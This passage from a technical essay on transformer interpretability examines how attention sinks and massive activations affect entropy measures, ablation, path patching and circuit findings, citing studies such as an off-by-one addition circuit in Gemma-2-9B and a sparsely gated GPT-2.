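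Attention does become more concentrated in the middle layers, and that finding doesn't depend on the entropy of the token vectors. But BOS is the same in every text, so it can't help a classifier tell texts apart. Good embeddings in the middle layers must come from the other tokens, which barely affect the entropy. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds only a loose match between low entropy and good embeddings. Near the entropy minimum, performance on tests of meaning was weak and the influence of the particular words was strongest. Representations separated cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

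The ablation that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran fits both readings. They removed an early feed-forward block's contribution to BOS in LLaMA3-8B, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5, where it normally falls to 0.02. The sinks vanished as well. This confirms that the BOS vector causes the drop, but it would do so whether or not the other tokens were compressed. (The authors also note models where the sinks persist after the compression has gone, which agrees with Li's clamping results for GPT-2 and Pythia.)

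A more direct check would recompute the entropy on the intact model, leaving BOS out of the calculation. No one seems to have published this, but Delisle and Tan report similar figures. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the leading direction explained 97% of the variance with the first position included and 3% without it. If no direction explains more than 3%, the ordinary tokens must occupy at least 33 effective directions. Delisle and Tan used a different matrix, pooling tokens from many texts and subtracting the average vector first, so the ordinary tokens of one text may still share a large common component. Even so, the near-total collapse in this model seems to come from how it is measured.

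For the same reason, higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean richer representations. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that representations in the middle layers of an ordinary model collapse into very few directions, and that a model with narrower middle layers avoids this. Smaller massive activations could produce the same result. To distinguish the two explanations, one could drop the tokens with massive activations, or scale every token's vector to the same length, before computing the entropy.

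### Off-by-one addition

The attention sink did not visibly distort the analysis of one well-documented circuit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied how models continue a list such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the expected answer is 7. It used path patching, which runs the model on two prompts, copies selected internal values from one run into the other and follows the effect along chosen routes. The second prompt had ordinary sums, so copying values from it should change the answer from 7 to 6 if the copied part carries the extra 1.

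In Gemma-2-9B, which has 672 heads, they found a circuit of 18 in three groups:

- Eight heads, at the answer of each worked example, attend to the "=" just before it and register that the answer is unexpected.
- Six heads, at the final "=", attend to those earlier answers and write the "+1".
- Four heads in the last two layers attend mainly to the current token and BOS, and seem to finalise the output.

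Many of these heads also attend to BOS, but Ye and colleagues found that they do so mostly at positions that don't matter for the task. Heads attend to BOS by default where they are inactive, much like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Averaging attention over all positions would have made BOS look like the main target of these heads. Ye and colleagues avoided this by tracing causal effects to specific positions.

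Ye and colleagues also compared ablation methods. With 16 worked examples, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. Ablating the six "+1" heads reduced this to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. The result was the same whether they ablated with zeros, with averages taken at the final "=", or with values from the paired prompt. Ablating six random heads changed little. So zero-ablation isn't always misleading. These heads write something specific to the task at one position, and the model apparently doesn't need any constant they add.

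Ye and colleagues also found that two heads in LLaMA2-7B's version of the circuit attended heavily to one early token, apparently the first line break. This looks like the model's line-break sink, and they suggest that the attention to it is a no-op too. A control that removed only BOS from the attention maps would have missed it.

### A GPT-2 with almost no sink

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took the opposite approach and changed the model. They continued training GPT-2 with a gate on every pair of tokens:

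$$G_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i\cdot k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j\le i} G_{i,j}\,A_{i,j}\,v_j$$

Each gate is either 0 or 1, and training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near a target of 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. Only 0.22% of the connections stayed open.

The sink largely disappeared. In the original GPT-2, attention to BOS rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, it appears mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 on (counting from zero). The penalty should have this effect. In a 64-token text, a head that attends to BOS from every position uses 64 of the 2,080 connections the causal mask allows, or about 3%, which is far more than the average head has left. A head that closes all its gates outputs exactly zero, so it doesn't need a sink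 to keep its output small.

BOS may still affect attention to other tokens even when its own gate is closed. The gates multiply the attention weights after softmax, so BOS can take most of the softmax weight, which lowers the weights on the other tokens, before its own connection is closed. If Draye and colleagues measured attention after the gates, as seems likely, their figures don't rule this out.

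The circuits in the sparse model were much smaller. On a letter-copying task, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one. Across the other tasks, in GPT-2 and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Draye and colleagues tried both zero- and mean-ablation on each model and kept whichever gave the smaller circuit. This answers the objection that zeroing a needed constant had inflated the original model's circuits.

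We can't attribute the smaller circuits to the missing sink, because the penalty also removed nearly every other connection. Only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in the two models. Training rearranged the computation, so the small circuit isn't a simpler description of what the original GPT-2 was doing. A fairer test of the sink's role would run the same circuit search on models that differ mainly in having a sink, such as the gated and ungated models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained.

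### Does every circuit analysis need a control?

Sinks can distort many methods, but not every study needs to add a control for them. Patching between matched prompts already controls for sinks. If both prompts start with the same token, the sink's value vector is the same in both, so it cancels when researchers compare a head's outputs on the two prompts.

A head's share of attention on the sink can differ between two prompts, so its outputs can differ because the head was on for one prompt and nearly off for the other. Patching the head's output would correctly show that the head matters, but not whether it read different information or the same information at a different strength. To find out, a researcher can patch only the attention pattern and keep the original values, then do the reverse.

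Ye and colleagues found a head of roughly this kind. Their 18-head circuit recovered 78.4% of the effect, so they searched for the missing part and identified head 0 in layer 40. At the "=" signs, this head attends to its own position when the sums are ordinary but not when they are off by one. Ye and colleagues think it helps by weakening the ordinary answer. Their first search missed it because its direct effect on the output was below their 2% threshold.

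Whether a study needs to control for sinks and massive activations therefore depends on its claim. It needs a control if it infers heads' roles from attention maps, zeroes components, ranks SAE features on raw activations or compares layers by entropy. A study that explains the difference between two prompts with the same first token, length and punctuation can mostly ignore them, because their contribution is roughly the same in both prompts.

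Neither Draye and colleagues nor Delisle and Tan report a published circuit whose conclusion changed after someone controlled for the sink, and the off-by-one circuit held up under all three ablation methods. The case for controls rests on the mechanisms by which sinks can distort an analysis and on evidence of distorted rankings.

The closest thing to an overturned result is Delisle and Tan's test of subject–verb agreement. They chose five of the 50 top-ranked features and changed their activations to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With the uncorrected ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they dropped the features aligned with PC1, it worked 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the ranking was already sound, it worked 64–65% of the time with or without this correction. Researchers use such rankings to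 choose which features to trace, so in the first three models, a circuit built from the top of the uncorrected list would probably have started from the wrong features.
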